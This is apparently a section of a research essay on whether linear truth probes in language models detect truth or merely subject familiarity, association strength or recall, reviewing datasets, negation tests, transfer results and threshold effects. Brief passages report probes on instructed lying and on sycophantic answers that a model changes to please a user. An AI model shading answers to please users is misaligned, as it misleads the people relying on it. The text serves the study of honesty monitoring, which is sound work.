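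Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the True-False dataset in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* Some of its true statements may be too specialised for the model, while some of its false ones are absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. They also note that some properties are harder than others, since an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, but a city could be in any of many countries.

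A dataset can be limited to facts the model knows without being limited to famous ones. GeoNames lists about 25,000 places with more than 15,000 people. If a model could correctly locate only a tenth of them, a researcher could still use 2,500 places, more than three times as many as Marks and Tegmark used, and many would have far fewer than 500,000 inhabitants.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* and Servedio and colleagues both describe ways to check a model's knowledge directly. *Localizing Lying in Llama* prompted LLaMA-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully whether each True-False statement was true, and kept only the statements for which the model gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.85. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter version, on the assumption that the larger model would know what the smaller one did.

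Servedio and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For each true sentence, they substitute every other value of the same property that occurs in the dataset and rank all the versions from least to most unexpected. They keep the fact only if the true version is among the first k, where

k = α × (number of versions)

and α is a fraction that they choose in advance. With 100 possible countries and α at 0.1, for example, the correct country would have to be among the ten least unexpected.

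I think the ranking is the more promising method for including obscure subjects. It compares sentences about the same town, so a rare name makes all of them less expected without necessarily changing their order. If the model has learned where the town is, the right country can still rank near the top. A threshold of 0.85 is more likely to remove facts that the model has learned but predicts with less confidence, which may often be about less familiar subjects.

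Neither check would justify applying results from famous subjects to all the others. Azaria and Mitchell's own example of a model error concerns Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has begun to write that the town is in "the republic of" cannot correctly finish with Morocco, which is a kingdom, and may write Niger instead. They add that a model asked to continue with the town's population might have no figure to draw on and could only guess. A probe meant to catch errors would need to work in cases like these, but a dataset restricted to large cities and companies has few of them.

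Checking statements one at a time can also introduce a bias. If a model tends to answer "true" when it is unsure, it would judge the true statement about an unfamiliar city correctly and the false one incorrectly, so only the true statement would stay in the dataset. Both statements would more often remain for familiar cities. The remaining true statements would then be about less familiar places, on average, than the remaining false ones, and a probe could use that difference to tell them apart. To prevent this, a researcher would have to keep or remove the two statements about each city together.

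## How can familiarity matter when each subject appears in both a true and a false statement?

A probe cannot use familiarity to tell which statement in a balanced pair is true. "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China" have the same, equally famous subject. A classifier that looked only at the subject would label both statements the same way, so its accuracy would be 50%. Marks and Tegmark used such pairs for their city statements, so their probes must have relied on something other than the city's fame.

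This is a serious objection to the idea that familiarity explains the success of truth probes, and it applies to newer datasets too. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset that gives every subject one true object and one false one, using facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection drawn from Wikidata. The false object is always the true object of some other subject. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the United States Marine Corps.

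### What balancing rules out

The formula for the difference-in-means probe shows how far this protection goes. One can think of the activation for a statement as the sum of three parts:

activation = subject part + object part + combination part

The subject part depends only on the subject and includes any trace of its fame. The object part depends only on the object, which in the city statements is the country. The combination part includes everything that depends on which subject is paired with which object.

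Suppose that one number in the subject part measures fame, and that it is 9 for Paris and 2 for Mâcon. Each city appears once among the true statements and once among the false ones, so the number averages 5.5 in both groups and the difference is 0. The whole subject part cancels in the same way. The object part roughly cancels too, because each country is about as common among Marks and Tegmark's false statements as among their true ones. What remains is

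θ ≈ average combination part of the true statements − average combination part of the false ones

The token at which the probe reads the model also matters. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a single "truth axis" to pairs of true and false sentences, and compared sentences with and without a final full stop. Without the full stop, the last token is the object itself, and the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 before the models had done any processing, when it should have been 0.5. With the full stop, both sentences in a pair end in the same token, so the object's identity cannot leak in this way.

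Balancing therefore rules out fame as what a probe detects, but the probe could still work better on famous subjects, because the combination part may differ a lot between the two statements about Paris and hardly at all between the two about a village. This could happen in three ways.

### The probe may read association strength

Even when each subject appears in both a true and a false statement, the two statements differ in how strongly their terms are associated. Baghdad, for example, is more strongly associated with Iraq than with China. The true statement in nearly every pair will have the stronger association, so a probe could score very well on these pairs by detecting association alone.

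Familiarity would affect how well such a probe works. A model trained on many thousands of texts about Paris and France can learn to associate Paris much more strongly with France than with Peru. If a village appears in only three texts, the difference between the right country and a wrong one may be too small to detect.

Some evidence suggests that models readily learn associations of this kind. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them, and that the two kinds of information are stored in different layers. Resetting the upper layers after training on ordinary narrative text removed the co-occurrence statistics and helped the model learn the facts. The experiments covered only new facts that models learned in additional training, so the results may not apply to how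 a model first learned about Paris.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared how often a subject and object appear together in pretraining data with how often each appears individually. For each of 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, they looked for a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the object. They tested each map by using it to edit a subject's representation, for example to make the model predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and measured how often this worked.

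The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects and 0.59 for that of objects. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, the maps worked almost perfectly once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

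These results make it plausible that familiarity matters through association, because how often two terms appear together affects the model more than how well known either one is. But the maps predict an object from a subject, whereas a truth probe judges a complete statement, so the results don't show that any truth probe relies on association.

### The probe may read whether recall matches the claim

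A model may also retrieve the right object and compare it with the one in the sentence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier research that describes retrieval in three steps. When a model processes the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers add stored attributes to the representation of Obama, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers pick out "Honolulu". If the sentence then names a city, the model can register whether it is the expected one.

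In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed how such a comparison could produce a signal that a linear probe can detect. They trained very small models on sequences of a subject, its object, a second subject and its object. Either both objects were correct or the data generator picked both at random, so a model could predict the second object better if it used the correctness of the first. In one typical setting, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

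In their simplest version, every subject and object has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. After reading subject x and object y, the model holds the sum

−α₁ · x + α₂ · (the subject memorised for y) + β₁ · (the object memorised for x) − β₂ · y

where all four coefficients are positive. If y is the correct object, the subject memorised for y is x and the object memorised for x is y, so the terms partly cancel. The squared length of the sum is then

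- for the correct object: (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)²
- for a wrong object: α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂²

The sum is shorter for a true statement, and the difference in squared length is 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length, which turns this difference into one that a linear probe can detect.

With all four coefficients at 1, the squared length is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. If the model never learned the fact, the two terms that depend on memory disappear, so α₂ and β₁ are 0 and the squared length is 2 for both statements. The pair is still balanced, but nothing in the activations separates its true statement from its false one. The original model uses the same coefficients for every fact, so letting them vary is an extension of it. Ravfogel and colleagues present the original model as one possible mechanism and doubt that it is the only one.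 In their training data, the "true" object is the one that appears most often with the subject.

Recognising the subject of a statement is different from recalling a fact that matches the claim. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to known or unknown entities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. The same directions worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the 2B model, the model refused to answer almost every question in a test on unknown entities. Strengthening this direction also weakened the attention that normally extracts facts about an entity, so the direction affects recall too.

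Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found that a linear probe for familiarity transfers between topics too. He tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes trained to tell famous names from invented ones in one group averaged an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the others. The results also show that a model can recognise a name without being able to recall facts about it. Even the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19.

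The familiarity signal seems to be finely graded in some models but not in others. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka compared familiarity scores with Wikipedia page views for 1,200 real Polish entities. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which could still distinguish real names from invented ones.

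Recognition of the subject can't by itself separate the statements in a balanced pair, because the model recognises Baghdad equally well in both. It would help indirectly, by helping the model recall the relevant fact, which makes the true and false statements easier to separate. Without balanced pairs, recognition could also help a probe directly. For example, if most of a model's correct answers concern famous subjects, a probe could use recognition to guess which answers are correct.

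### How closely recall follows frequency

The recall route depends on models remembering frequent facts better than rare ones, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its object. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

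That figure describes the overall trend and overstates how well frequency predicts whether the model recalls a particular fact. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall with a simple frequency cut-off. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, predicted correctly for 82% of facts. But OLMo-7B recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been nearly as accurate. The best cut-off for Spanish predicted correctly for only 60% of facts, partly because the model could recall some facts that were rare in Spanish but common in English.

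The same pattern appears when researchers control the training data. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on the same English Wikipedia text and asked them to choose the correct object from a list. The models were right on 26% to 33% of facts whose subject and object appeared together in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and on 79% to 89% of the more frequent ones. This gap appeared in four different model designs.

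The order of the two terms also matters. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used relations that hold in both directions, such as being married or being siblings. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers counted how often each name appeared in the training data of the OLMo models, then asked the models about each fact in both directions.

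In 1,005 marriages, one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. OLMo2-32B, the largest model in the study, confirmed 70.9% of these marriages when the question started with the frequent name and 45.0% when it started with the rare one. When both names were frequent, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, not a significant difference. Sibling and twin-town facts showed similar asymmetries, but facts about which places share a border mostly did not.

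The two names appear together equally often whichever way the question is asked, so a simple count of joint appearances cannot explain the gap. Retrieval that starts from the subject explains it better, because a model has more to retrieve about a frequent name. This favours the recall route over the simplest version of the association route, although an association could be stronger in one direction than the other.

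He and colleagues asked only about true facts, so a model more willing to say "yes" about famous people would produce the same asymmetry without knowing more about them. Adding a false spouse for each subject would test this, since a general willingness to say "yes" would also raise the false statement's score.

In a statement such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", the subject is a city and the object is a country. Choosing less familiar cities makes the subject rarer, while the object usually remains a familiar country. A rare subject with a frequent object is the harder combination in He and colleagues' results, so if the effect is real, using less familiar cities would tend to make a city dataset harder.

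### The probe may read truth on a scale fitted to familiar subjects

The third possibility is that the probe detects truth, but the signal is weaker for unfamiliar subjects and the threshold suits only familiar ones. In a hypothetical example, a probe's scores have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in every group. False statements average 0, while true statements average 8 for famous cities and 2 for obscure ones. The researchers train the probe on famous cities, so they set the threshold at 4, halfway between 0 and 8.

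For famous cities, both averages are two standard deviations from the threshold, and the probe classifies 97.7% of true statements and 97.7% of false ones correctly. For obscure cities, it still gets 97.7% of the false statements right. But the average true statement is now one standard deviation below the threshold, so only 15.9% of true statements pass. Accuracy is the average of the two:

(97.7% + 15.9%) ÷ 2 = 56.8%

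The AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages and the spread of the scores. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, it is

AUROC = Φ(distance ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

This gives Φ(8 ÷ 2.83) = 0.998 for famous cities and Φ(2 ÷ 2.83) = 0.76 for obscure ones. The best threshold for obscure cities would be 1, halfway between 0 and 2, with an accuracy of only 69.1%.

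| | Famous cities | Obscure cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of false statements | 0 | 0 |
| Average score of true statements | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy with the threshold at 4 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy with the best threshold | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Accuracy is 40.9 percentage points lower for obscure cities than for famous ones. A better threshold would recover 12.3 of those points. No threshold can recover the other 28.6, because true and false statements about obscure cities are closer together.

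Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two problems. If all the scores for obscure cities were instead 6 points lower than those for famous ones, false statements would average −6 and true ones 2. With the threshold at 4, accuracy on obscure cities would be 57.9%, almost the same as before. But the AUROC would be 0.998, and moving the threshold to −2 would restore accuracy to 97.7%. In this case the probe's scores still separate true statements from false ones, and only the threshold is wrong.

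AUROC alone has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show that the probe, at its current threshold, rejects most true statements about obscure cities. Researchers therefore need to report both measures separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In a test set where nine cities in ten are famous, the probe in the table would have an overall AUROC of 0.974 despite its weak result on the obscure ones.

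Results from real probes suggest that both problems can occur. Vicidomini tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 45 pairs about common facts such as capitals and currencies, and on 250 pairs from CounterFact. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. The AUROC of the single truth axis was 0.938 on the common facts and 0.792 on CounterFact. A probe that could use the whole activation scored higher on both, at 0.989 and 0.854, but its AUROC fell by a similar amount.

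If the axis scores were bell-shaped, as in the example, true and false statements would be about 2.2 standard deviations apart for the common facts and 1.2 for CounterFact. A misplaced threshold cannot explain the drop, because AUROC does not use one. A failure to transfer cannot explain it either, because Vicidomini fitted a new axis to each dataset. But the datasets differ in more than familiarity, and there are only 45 pairs. Weaker associations or failed recall could also have reduced the distance.

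Evidence for a shift in all the scores is harder to find, partly because of how researchers process their data. Marks and Tegmark centre the activations by subtracting the dataset's average activation from each one. Doing this to the obscure cities in the example would in effect move the threshold from 4 to 1 and raise accuracy from 56.8% to 69.1%. Centring is reasonable for studying how a model represents truth, but someone checking a single statement about a village has no such dataset to average and would have to use the threshold from the famous cities.

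*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives an example of such a shift, though one caused by the format of the text. The researchers trained probes on plain statements and applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, but the scores had a different offset. Unfamiliar subjects might shift the scores in a similar way, but finding out would require a test that varies familiarity.

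### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations predict high scores on affirmative statements about familiar subjects, but they differ on other kinds of statement. Like a probe that reads association, a probe that reads a simple match with recall would misclassify negated statements. It would label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false, since Australia is not the country the model recalls for Paris. Vicidomini's axis behaved similarly, with an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements after fitting on affirmative ones.

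False claims can separate association from recall if they link two familiar things that often appear together. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for many years. Obama and Chicago are strongly associated, even though the claim is false. A probe that reads what the model recalls would reject the claim if the model retrieves Honolulu, but accept it if the model retrieves Chicago. Datasets with randomly chosen false objects contain few claims like this, because a random country usually has little connection with the city it is paired with.

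A real probe could combine several of these signals, so its results may fall between the rows below. The table assumes training on affirmative statements about familiar subjects. The last row describes an ideal probe for comparison.

| What the probe reads | Negated statements | Obscure subjects | Invented subjects | False claims that link two familiar things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association strength | False ones score above true ones | True and false ones score close together, so AUROC falls | Low scores, so it calls them false | High scores, so it wrongly calls them true |
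| Match between recall and the claim | False ones score above true ones, unless the signal takes "not" into account | AUROC falls where the model cannot recall the fact | Low scores, since there is nothing to match | Correct if the model recalls the right object, wrong if it recalls the associated one |
| Truth, on a scale fitted to familiar subjects | Correct for familiar subjects | Accuracy falls, and a new threshold recovers some or all of the loss | Scores bunch together, and the verdict depends on the threshold | Correct if the model knows the fact |
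| Truth, on the same scale for all subjects | Correct | As accurate as for familiar subjects, if the model knows the fact | No known fact to detect, so no reliable verdict | Correct if the model knows the fact |

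## Do the reported transfer results rule out shared familiarity?

The published transfer results are strong evidence that good truth probes measure more than association strength. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that probes measure whether a claim matches what the model recalls. There is almost no evidence on whether probes measure truth on a scale fitted to familiar subjects, because researchers nearly always train and test on familiar subjects.

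### Testing on a held-out topic

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five of the six True-False topics and tested it on the sixth. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was more flexible than a linear probe. Its accuracy averaged 0.83 across the six topics with activations from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B.

Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. They also made a harder version of five topics, in which the model finds the false statements about as plausible as the true ones, and tested classifiers trained on the original statements.

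| Test topic | Azaria and Mitchell | Repeat by Servedio and colleagues | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Inventions | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Scientific facts | 0.83 | 0.81 | Not included |
| Animals | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Elements | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Clues that belong to a single topic, such as a country that appears mostly in true sentences, cannot explain these scores. Clues in the wording that carry over between topics are also an unlikely explanation, because the same kind of classifier averaged only 0.54 with activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model whose activations also reflect the wording.

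The transfer results don't rule out any of the three familiarity explanations. The true sentences usually link more closely associated terms than the false ones do, so a probe that detects association could transfer between topics. A probe that detects whether a claim matches what the model recalls would also transfer. Most of the subjects are well known, so a scale fitted to familiar subjects would work on the held-out topic too.

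The order of the topics by accuracy does not match how well known their subjects are. Accuracy was higher for inventions than for animals, although most people know the llama better than the inventor Narinder Singh Kapany. Elements came last, even though chemistry textbooks cover them. This may be because a familiar element can have unfamiliar properties. For example, far fewer texts mention indium's group in the periodic table than mention indium. Differences between the properties tested could also explain the order.

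The harder version tests whether the classifiers depend on how expected a sentence is. Servedio and colleagues compared perplexities and used a false sentence only if

perplexity of the false sentence < 1.1 × perplexity of the true sentence

Many of the false sentences were less surprising than the true ones. Accuracy barely fell for cities, so the classifiers must use more than plausibility for that topic. Accuracy for animals fell from 0.79 to 0.58, which suggests that implausible claims, such as that zebras fly, had made the original test too easy.

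This is only a partial test of association strength. Servedio and colleagues found that the models favoured certain objects regardless of the subject. A false sentence could therefore have low perplexity because it ends in a frequently mentioned country, even if the model does not associate that country with the city. They also kept only facts the model knows, which probably made the remaining facts more familiar on average.

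### From number words to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. Every type of probe scored above 95% in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. The training statements named no city, company or person, so the probes cannot have learned a feature specific to famous names.

The training set also gave the probes no way to use the association between two numbers. It contained both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so each pair of numbers appeared four times:

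- Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true)
- Fifty-four is larger than eighty-one. (false)
- Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. (true)
- Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. (false)

Every statement contains the same two numbers, and each number comes first in one true statement and one false one. A probe can therefore separate true statements from false ones only by using information about how the numbers combine with "larger" or "smaller".

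The training set needs both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, because a high first number suggests truth in the former and falsehood in the latter. Garg lists Marks and Tegmark's published scores for difference-in-means probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". Accuracy was 0.07 for the 13B model and 0.55 for the 70B model. The 13B probe had evidently learned something close to the size of the first number.

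The success on Spanish words is therefore good evidence that the probe did not learn only association strength. It is also some evidence that the probe does more than detect whether a statement matches a stored fact, since a model can work out that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four without having memorised that comparison. But the model might produce the same mismatch signal whether it recalls an answer or works it out. A probe could then learn the signal from numbers and apply it to words.

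Text probability remains a possible explanation for this result. On the Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. If the model also assigns higher probability to true number comparisons than to false ones, a probe that learned to track probability from those comparisons would do well on the translations.

The result gives no evidence about whether the probe's scale suits unfamiliar subjects, because the number words and the Spanish words are all common.

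### Negation as a test of association strength

By combining the city statements with their negations, Marks and Tegmark built a training set in which association carries no information about truth.

Suppose that the strength of association is 5 for Paris and France and 1 for Paris and Peru. The four statements are then:

| Statement | True? | Association strength |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | 5 |
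| Paris is in Peru. | No | 1 |
| Paris is not in Peru. | Yes | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | 5 |

The average association is (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 for the true statements and (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 for the false ones. The difference is 0, so association does not contribute to a difference-in-means direction.

Probes trained on this set had near-perfect scores on negated translations. A probe that measured only association strength would have had an accuracy close to 0 on those statements. These scores are the clearest evidence in Marks and Tegmark's work that a probe can detect more than association.

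The probes needed negated statements in their training data to do this reliably. In Garg's list, probes trained only on affirmative city statements and tested on the negated ones have an accuracy of 0.75 for the 13B model but only 0.37 for the 70B model, which is worse than guessing. Much of the published work on truth probes trains them on affirmative statements, and association strength could still explain the results of those probes unless a test on negated statements rules it out.

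The layer also matters. Probes on early layers ranked negated statements the wrong way round, and to find out why, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both directions separate true statements from false ones, but along the first, the two groups swap sides when the sentence contains "not", while along the second they stay on the same sides.

At layer 7, the direction that depends on "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. This pattern is consistent with the model first representing something like association, then combining it with the "not" to compute whether the sentence is true. If so, a probe on an early layer would detect association, though one on a later layer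 could detect truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a similar test on eight Llama models and the six topics that Bürger and colleagues had assembled. They trained probes on the affirmative statements for each topic and tested them on the negated ones. The number of topics on which the probes worked rose with the general ability of the model:

| Model | Topics on which probes worked, out of six |
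|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. Their choice of layer may explain some of the failures. They used layer 12 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that, at the same layer of the instruction-tuned version, the direction dependent on "not" was still as strong as the general one. Later layers might have given better results.

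In both studies, the training and test sets contain the same facts. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" is then tested on "Paris is not in France". Because only the negation changes, this is a good test of whether the probe detects association rather than truth, but it cannot show whether the probe would work on less familiar facts.

Success on negated statements is also consistent with a version of the recall explanation. A model could recall that Paris is in France, check whether the sentence names France, and reverse the result if the sentence contains "not". When the model can recall the fact, this procedure gives the statement's correct truth value. The recall explanation therefore predicts different results from truth detection only for facts the model recalls poorly, and none of these tests includes many such facts.

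### Probable text and surface wording

Marks and Tegmark ran a separate control for text probability. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text, each up to 100 tokens long, and ended each with either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of passage apart and used them to classify true and false statements.

These probes worked on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable, such as the negated city statements. Truth probes that work on negated statements therefore detect more than the probability of the text, but this control does not test for familiarity.

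The evidence from changing the models' activations is less clear. In the 13B model, adding the difference-in-means direction for probable text moved the output on false translations 70% of the way to the output on true ones. The direction from city statements moved it only slightly further. In the 70B model, the direction for probable text moved the output 68% of the way, which was further than the direction from city statements moved it.

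The two directions differed more when Marks and Tegmark subtracted them to make true translations look false. Subtracting the direction for probable text moved the output 54% of the way in the 13B model and 27% in the 70B model, compared with 90% and 89% for the city direction. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the probability direction works so well because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would better separate truth from probability.

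Garg's wording-only classifiers, from October 2026, rule out a different explanation, that the probes rely on wording. Apart from the number comparisons, wording is a poor predictor of truth in most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.53 on both the company statements and CounterFact, and 0.62 on CommonClaim.

Garg then expresses a probe's score as a share of the gap between the wording baseline and a perfect score:

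share of the gap = (probe score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

On the transfer from numbers to Spanish words, wording alone scores 0.49 and the probe scores 0.97. The probe therefore closes (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the gap between wording alone and a perfect score.

That 94% still includes any effect of familiarity. A classifier given only the letters of "Paris" and "Mâcon" has no information about which city appeared more often in the model's training data, but the model's activations can carry that information. Garg describes the gap as what the model adds through computation or knowledge from its training. A strong association between Paris and France also comes from training, so it would raise the probe's score without raising the baseline.

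### Transfer between five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues trained probes on each of FLEED's five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and their AUROCs stayed high on the other kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

Association strength alone could not produce such a score if many of the false claims are plain negations. "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly" link the same two things, so a probe that read association would rank them no better than chance. If a share q of the false claims were like this, and the probe ranked all the others perfectly, its AUROC would be

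AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

With a third of the false claims negated, it could not exceed 0.83.

But the negations give a probe another clue. In four of the five kinds of statement, "not" and "no" are signs of falsehood, so a probe could score highly by combining them with association strength. A wording baseline like Garg's would measure how much this clue helps.

The ethical statements are a useful check because they have a different form. Each describes an action and ends with either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either verdict can be correct. Most involve no well-known person or place, so they contain no link between a famous subject and its object for a probe to detect. Transfer between ethical and factual statements is therefore better evidence of a general signal than transfer from one set of famous names to another. Familiarity could still matter in a broader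 sense, since models will have been trained on many similar judgements.

The recall explanation fits the fictional statements particularly well. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's story but not in the real world. If a probe trained on empirical facts classifies it as true, the probe must be detecting something that real and fictional facts share, such as agreement with what the model has learned from text. But when the characters are as famous as Frodo, the test changes the kind of truth while keeping the subjects almost as familiar.

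One of the false claims about fiction, that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark, is a better test than most. Tony Stark is another hero in the same films, and the two names often appear together. Association strength would therefore favour the claim, while recall of "Steve Rogers" would count against it. Separate scores for claims like this one would be more informative than the average over the whole dataset.

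Ying and colleagues also found failures that familiarity cannot easily explain. They took statements from the True-False dataset and asked the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because a true statement breaks this instruction, they labelled true statements as lies. Probes trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on FLEED, well below chance. The instruction and the meaning of the labels had changed, but the subjects were as familiar as before.

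The failure on answers that a model changes to please a user supports the same conclusion. The two examples in each pair of that test share a question, so the familiarity of its subject cannot separate honest answers from dishonest ones. Probes trained on the FLEED statements other than the ethical ones reached an AUROC of 0.74 on this test in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Chat training is unlikely to make the subjects of science questions much less familiar, so the change in the model's behaviour better explains the drop.

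### Why probes fail between question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, were much more pessimistic about transfer. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets, used another model to mark the answers, and trained linear probes to predict which answers were correct. Most of the probes lost much of their accuracy when tested on other datasets.

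The exceptions were three sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where probes trained on one set worked on the others. Probes did not transfer well between these three and BioASQ, a set of biology questions, or between these three and two sets of mathematical problems.

Familiarity could explain part of this pattern. Each example in these datasets is a question and the model's own answer, so there are no balanced pairs, and a probe could do well by detecting how familiar the subject is. That signal would transfer from one general-knowledge dataset to another. It would help little with arithmetic, where a model can get a problem about apples wrong however familiar apples are.

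A probe would work across the three general-knowledge sets whether it detected truth or familiarity, so the successful transfers are not evidence against shared familiarity.

The failures to transfer are no better as evidence for the familiarity explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A biology question may have a less familiar subject than a trivia question, but it may also call for a different kind of answer. The mathematical problems require calculation instead of recall. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was small compared with the difference between tasks.

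Poulis and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the task while using only knowledge of where cities are. One of their harder statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Judging it requires the same kind of fact as "The city of Paris is in France", plus some counting. Transfer became much worse as the number of steps increased. Task difficulty can therefore disrupt transfer even when every subject is familiar, and it may be enough to explain the failures on mathematics.

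Low cosine similarity between two probe directions is weak evidence that the probes detect unrelated things. Azizian and colleagues use it to support their conclusion, reporting that most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But this measure gives equal weight to every dimension, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that it was close to zero for most pairs of probes in their study, including some that transferred almost perfectly. After they gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most, similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, up from 56%. The drop in AUROC between tasks is a better reason to doubt that one probe will work everywhere.

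Even with more varied training data from six of the tasks, probes did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained directly on it. A more complicated classifier, which could send different inputs to 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe.

The same experiments also show that a threshold that suits one set of questions can be badly wrong for another. With the usual threshold, probes trained on six tasks accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers on the seventh, and more than 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Azizian and colleagues then used a method that sets a more cautious threshold for new tasks. This cut the average to 9%, but the probes also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 24% instead of 52%. The explanation based on a scale fitted to familiar subjects also predicts that thresholds will transfer badly, but these tasks differ in too many other ways to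 show whether familiarity is the cause.

### Familiar facts on both sides

In most of the published tests, familiarity hardly differs between the training and test statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Change in familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The same cities, with "not" added | None |
| Single statements on six topics | Statements joined with "and" or "or" | None, since the training data covers the same facts |
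| Number comparisons | Spanish words | Very little, since both use common words |
| Five True-False topics | The sixth topic | Varies, but most subjects are well known |
| One kind of truth in FLEED | Another kind | Probably small, though hard to judge for logic and ethics |
| Cities or number comparisons | CounterFact | Larger, but some sentences are also ambiguous or malformed |
| Single statements on six topics | MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Probably larger, but the questions are also harder |

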